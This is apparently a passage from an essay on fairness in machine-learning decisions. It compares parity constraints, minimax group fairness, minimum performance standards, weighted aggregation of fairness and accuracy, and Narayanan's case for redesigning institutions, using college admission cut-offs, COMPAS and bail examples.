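The proposal is simple and avoids much unnecessary loss of accuracy, but it depends on two conditions. First, the decision-maker must be allowed to use gender. If the law requires one cut-off for everybody, the designer can't correct the decision afterwards and may have to change the model. Second, prediction and decision must be separate. A language model that writes "he" after "doctor" has no later stage at which an official chooses a threshold. Where both conditions hold, the disagreement with Kearns and Roth is small, because they want to constrain an algorithm's outcomes, and a designer can do that by programming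 separate thresholds or by changing the predictor.

### Equality that helps nobody

A limit on the gap between two groups does not specify how to close it. In the loan example that the Cato Institute quotes, Kearns and Roth note that a lender can achieve parity either by refusing creditworthy applicants from one group or by lending to people in the other who will probably default. The first route is levelling down, which Meta's settlement also permits. Weerts and colleagues mention it as a standard objection to treating equality as valuable in itself. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) makes levelling down central to its case against current methods.

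When the college in the earlier example moved from separate cut-offs to statistical parity, it levelled down by rejecting 20 qualified women. The fairness constraint did not require the search to make anyone better off, so Kearns and Roth's warning about omissions applies to the constraint too.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), including Kearns and Roth, offer an alternative in *Minimax Group Fairness*. Instead of making the groups' error rates equal, the algorithm makes the highest one as low as possible:

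minimise the larger of error(women) and error(men)

With a shared cut-off of 6, the college misjudges 20 percent of women and no men. With a cut-off of 4, it misjudges 20 percent of men and no women. With a cut-off of 5, it misjudges 10 percent of each, so a college following the minimax rule would choose 5. If it may use separate cut-offs, it would choose those instead, because they produce no errors, and the rule would give it no reason to reject the 20 women.

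The two approaches also differ when one group is harder to predict. If the lowest possible error is 10 percent for women and 5 percent for men, the only way to satisfy an equality constraint is to make the model worse for men. The minimax rule allows the men's error to stay at 5 percent.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend a similar change: setting a minimum standard of performance for each group. An employer could require a false rejection rate of no more than 10 percent for both women and men, and rejecting more applicants would not help it comply. However, meeting the standard may mean accepting more unqualified applicants. The college with a shared cut-off could meet it only with a cut-off of 4 or lower, which would admit at least 40 percent of the unqualified men.

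### What an optimiser cannot settle

All of these alternatives assume that designers can express fairness as a formula. Green and Hu (2018) reject that assumption in *The Myth in the Methodology*. Statistical definitions compare groups with each other, so they leave out what a person is owed regardless of how others are treated. COMPAS made many mistakes about both Black and white defendants, and equalising its error rates would have left most of those mistakes in place. Comparing groups also does not settle whether a prediction of future crime should affect a sentence at all.

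They also argue that numbers can change the purpose of a decision. A judge may want a sentence to prevent further crimes by the offender, deter other people, rehabilitate the offender and punish justly. Only the first goal has data suited to machine learning. A risk score can therefore lead judges to give prevention more weight, although no legislature voted for that change.

Kearns and Roth agree that choosing a point on the frontier is a political decision. The frontier answers part of the objection by giving the public something definite to argue about. But before the public sees the chart, someone has already chosen the groups, the measure and the outcome to predict. When the college changed its measure from false rejections to statistical parity, the order of its cut-offs reversed, and a vote on which point to choose on one chart would not have revealed that.

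If people do agree on what to measure, they still need to combine the measures. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues for a weighted sum:

overall value = w₁ × u₁(accuracy) + w₂ × u₂(fairness)

Each u converts a measurement into how much someone values it, and the weights reflect how much each goal matters. The sum can include several measures of accuracy and of fairness. Kinney derives this form from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The main premise is that if two gambles are equally good by every measure, they are equally good overall.

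A choice between two coin tosses gives a reason to doubt the premise. The first toss gives either an accurate, unfair model or a fair, inaccurate one. The second gives either a model that is both accurate and fair or one that is neither. Someone who cares only about accuracy has no preference between the tosses, and neither does someone who cares only about fairness. According to the premise, someone who cares about both should have no preference either. But a cautious person might prefer the first toss, because it can't produce a model that is neither accurate nor fair.

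Kinney accepts that this kind of caution makes sense when the gambles affect different people's well-being. He replies that accuracy and fairness are measures, not people, so no one is wronged if one of them turns out badly. The reply is weaker if the measures are women's and men's error rates, because those errors affect women and men.

The shape of each function u also matters. The college's cut-offs of 4, 5 and 6 lie on a straight line, so if value falls steadily with error and with the gap, the best choice is nearly always 4 or 6. If large gaps count disproportionately, 5 can be best. Kinney leaves the weights and these functions to moral and political debate. The theorem therefore shows only how to combine values that people have already settled on, which is less than Green and Hu are asking for.

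### Redesigning the institution

Narayanan would use fairness measures to diagnose problems but never as constraints. He thinks "Is this algorithm fair?" is the wrong question, because people experience the decisions of a whole institution. He gives the example of hiring software that scores video interviews. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance. One product gave a candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to the video. Such a tool could treat women and men equally and still be useless. Employers also use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs, which nobody would detect by checking one system at a time against any definition of fairness.

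How people use a model matters too. Narayanan cites a study of Kentucky, where judges began using risk scores when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although release rose by similar amounts for both groups within each county. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in mixed urban areas. A constraint on the scores would not have addressed this difference.

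Narayanan wants researchers to compare a wider range of remedies, including those that don't appear on a frontier comparing only models. An employer could recruit more widely among women, let rejected applicants appeal, or stop using a tool that doesn't work. A public programme could spend less on prediction and help more people. Research by Juan Carlos Perdomo suggests this is sometimes the better use of money.

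Kearns and Roth had already conceded much of this in their letter to researchers. They wrote that work on fairness focuses "myopically" on isolated learning problems, although decisions change people's incentives and behaviour. They hoped that game theory would help researchers study these wider effects. That is a plan for future work. It would not have fixed Amazon's tool, which needed to identify qualified people before anyone could usefully constrain it.

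Narayanan's view of how to choose goals is closer to Kearns and Roth's than it appears. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract. Lindblom thought they discover how much they care about freedom or security only by choosing between actual policies. This is a problem for step 2 of Kearns and Roth's proposal if a committee has to settle on a definition before it has seen any results. But a frontier is a set of actual policies, each shown with its consequences, and officials could compare several frontiers before choosing a definition. Narayanan also suggests choosing goals while building and testing models, so that people can see what each trade-off means in practice.
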